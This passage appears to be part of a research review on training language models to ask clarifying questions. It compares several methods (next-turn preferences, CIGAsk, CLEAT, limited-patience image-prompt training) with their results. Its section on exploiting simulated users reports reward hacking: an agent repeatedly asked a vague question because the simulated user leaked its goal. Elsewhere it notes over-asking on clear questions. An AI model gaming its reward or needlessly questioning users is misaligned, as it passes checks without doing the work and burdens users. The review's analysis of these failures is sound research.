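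The average measures only the decision to ask, so "Could you provide more context?" earns the same credit as "Which period are you asking about?" A test also needs to score the final answers, as Kuhn and colleagues did.

### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Rating each reply on its own may undervalue clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues instead continued each conversation for another turn with simulated users who meant different things by the same request, and preferred whichever response led to the right answer for more of those users.

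One question in the training data is where the Olympic Games were held in Greece. It has two accepted answers, Olympia for the ancient games and Athens for the modern ones, so there are two simulated users, one for each answer. Suppose the model's candidate responses are "Athens" and a question about whether the user means the ancient or the modern games. "Athens" satisfies one of the two users and scores 0.5. After the clarifying question, one user replies "ancient" and the other "modern". If the model then answers Olympia to the first and Athens to the second, the clarifying question scores 1, and training makes asking more likely.

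If the model answers Athens in both cases, the clarifying question also scores 0.5. The method breaks ties in favor of the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. The preferred response therefore depends on whether the model can use the reply, as well as on whether the user's question is ambiguous.

The study tested three small models on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. The scores are F1, which measures how well a model's answers to the different users match the accepted answers.

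| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the next turn | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Looking one turn ahead raised scores by 4 to 6 points compared with single-reply ratings, which the paper summarizes as a 5% gain. This gain was for models that asked for clarification on every question. Models that could choose whether to ask did so on 56% to 61% of the questions and scored much lower.

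Part of the benefit of always asking probably comes from hints. GPT-4 simulated the users in the test and could see the accepted answers. The software discarded any reply that contained the answer itself, but a reply could still hint at it. Given a question about the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, the model asked which individual or organization had won, and the simulated user replied "The individuals who won". The plural suggests more than one winner, and the model then named both Kailash Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai. A model that answered without asking named only Satyarthi. Zhang and colleagues take such cases as evidence that asking helps even when a question is clear, but hints seem a likelier explanation.

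The paper also reports a 3% improvement in judging when to ask. It counts answering at once as the right decision only if the question is clear and the model's direct answer would be correct. By this standard, the Llama 2 version was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% and 57.7% for two existing methods and 55.4% for random choice. Judged by people's labels of which questions are ambiguous, the model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance (52.1%), while a separate classifier trained on such labels got 59.0%. These labels may not be the best standard, since asking about an ambiguous question is pointless if the model can't use the reply. Still, the training improved what the models asked much more than their judgment of when to ask.

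### Rewarding individual questions

If a model asks three questions and then answers correctly, a reward for the final answer doesn't show which question helped. CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, gives each question its own reward. The total for a conversation is

R = F1 + 0.3 × Σ IGₜ + B

Here F1 measures how closely the final answer's words match the correct answer. IGₜ is the information gained from the user's reply to question t:

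IGₜ = ln P(y* | conversation with the reply) − ln P(y* | conversation without it)

P(y*) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the correct answer y*. Suppose the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises this probability from 20% to 80%. The log probability then rises by ln 4, or about 1.39, which adds 0.42 to the reward. A reply that only repeats the request adds almost nothing. Very large gains and losses are capped.

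B depends on whether the model should have asked:

| Request | Model asks | Model answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate about 1,300 sample conversations that included clarifying questions, but it still never asked any on the test. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using different parts of the reward and GPT-4o as the simulated user.

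| Reward | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Average right decisions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.581 |
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 53% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 57% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and B | 76.3% | 16.7% | 80% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 81% | 0.795 |

B did the most to make the model ask questions, and the information gain made those questions more useful. It also helped to have a frozen copy of the model score the questions. F1 fell to 0.607 when the model in training scored its own, perhaps because the scoring shifted as the model changed.

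The full version still asked for clarification too often, including on 26% of the clear questions. If the test has the same mix as the whole collection, with five clear questions for every ambiguous one, about six in ten of the model's requests were unnecessary. The reward may encourage this, because the model loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question but can earn more than that if the reply makes the correct answer much more likely. However, the same training made Gemma 2 9B ask for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones, so over-asking also depends on the model. Each figure comes from a single training run, and small differences may be due to chance.

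CIGAsk also needs someone to label every training question as ambiguous or clear. Few datasets have such labels, and annotators differ on what counts as ambiguous.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

A question may come before a right answer without having contributed to it, because the model might have succeeded anyway. In October 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, tested this directly during training. They stopped an agent partway through a conversation and ran the rest several times from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent first asked a particular question, and in the others it carried on. The value of the question is

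average score after asking − average score after carrying on

An agent that carries on can still ask something later, so this measures only what the added question contributes. A small second model, the controller, learns to predict this value, and the finished system asks whenever the prediction is above zero. The agent trains on the same runs, and as it improves, a question can become more valuable because the agent uses the reply better, or less valuable because the agent can do without it. Updating the controller throughout training therefore scored 1.3 to 6.7 points higher than freezing it at the start.

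After training with CLEAT, Qwen3 4B asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions in IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, compared with 65.7% before training and 77.5% with the best other method, imitation of sample conversations. Since its overall accuracy was lower than its accuracy on the vague instructions, it must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the clear ones.

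Knowing when to ask didn't ensure that the agent found out everything it needed. On IN3, it recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance, up from 54.3% before training. On AskMind, a test that removes facts from problems, it resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of the tasks.

CLEAT needs no labels for ambiguity, but it needs tasks that software can score and replay from the middle, which is impossible with a live user. Unless the test sets a penalty for questions, CLEAT also treats them as having no downside beyond the turn they use up, but a user might not welcome a question with a tiny predicted benefit.

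### Training within the effort users will spend

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to ask questions about image-generation requests, and made the user's patience part of the training. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and fifteen details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote the image prompt. Its reward was the share of hidden details that the prompt recovered.

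Training raised the share of hidden details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question per detail. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guessing.

The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could stop answering at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did no better than the version trained with patient users. With impatient simulated users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the other version.

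In a preregistered study with 456 rounds, 76 people then tried the untrained model and the version trained with patient users. In each round, a person looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to fifteen questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
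| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Gain in similarity to the photo's full description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photo | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained model's questions improved the results about twice as much, although people answered fewer of them. The gains are small on a similarity scale where a perfect match scores 1, and nobody asked the participants whether they could see the difference.

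It isn't clear that the trained model was less work for people to use. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer replies. The researchers suggest that people stopped sooner because they had said what mattered, but the long questions may have tired them instead. Some of the time saved was probably time spent waiting for the model, since the trained model used less than half as many tokens per round.

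The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. Because they also decided when the questions would end, the study tested what the model asked but not whether it could stop at the right point.

When the trained models in the simulations could decide for themselves when to stop asking questions, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail. This may be because training had always fixed the number of questions or left it to the user.

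A good average reward can hide the same fault. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes training a model to work out what a user is referring to, which can take up to three questions. In one run, the model stopped asking second questions partway through. By the end of training, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its average reward was still 0.881, not far below the 0.918 from another training method.

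### Exploiting the simulated user

Nearly all of this training relies on simulated users with fully defined goals, and a model can learn to exploit them. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user had instructions to reveal its goal gradually. The agent learned to keep asking "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" because the user revealed the next part each time. The vague question earned high rewards but didn't work in harder tasks that required precise questions. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

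*InfoPO* (2026) checks for this fault after training by comparing the information reward for specific questions, such as a request for an order number, with the reward for generic ones like "Could you tell me more?". It holds reply length equal because a long reply can change what an agent does next without containing the missing fact.

A model can also adapt to one simulated user's habits. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a simulated user whose wording hardly varied kept earning high rewards in training, but did worse and worse when GPT-4.1 played the user. An agent trained with a more varied version of the same user earned lower rewards in training but eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

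An unreliable simulated user can teach a model to ask less often. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a small Qwen model as the simulated user, the Qwen model's replies matched the user's real meaning in only one of the eight conversations they checked. For example, it might name the wrong year when asked which period the user meant. Good questions then earned little or no reward, and the trained model asked for clarification on only 46% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 87% before. Real users also misremember things, so training a model on their replies could have the same effect.

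### Outside the training domain

The CIGAsk paper says that its method transfers to other collections, but for the main results the researchers trained a new model on each one. They also tested the model trained on financial tables on questions from two general collections, without retraining it. It asked for more information on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of those from Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches. Some of its requests were sensible, such as asking which year a user meant by "this month" in a question about who had won the Oscar for best director.

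Li and colleagues see these low rates as a sign of good restraint. That is plausible for TriviaQA, where most questions are clear. But Zhang and colleagues report that annotators judged about 56% of the Natural Questions they examined to be ambiguous. If a similar share of the questions in Li and colleagues' sample were ambiguous, the model missed most of them, which suggests that much of the skill it learned on financial tables didn't transfer to Natural Questions.

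CLEAT did better in a milder test. Huang and colleagues trained it on two games from a collection called UserGym and tested it on two others. In one of these, which resembles 20 Questions, it scored 57.7%, compared with 49.1% for the untrained model. Training the model to imitate sample conversations instead lowered its score to 39.0%. CLAM, which changes only the prompts, raised the untrained model's score for travel planning from 26.7% to 46.2% but lowered its score in the 20 Questions-like game from 49.1% to 20.3%. This may be because CLAM has the model ask only when a request looks ambiguous, while the game consists entirely of asking questions.
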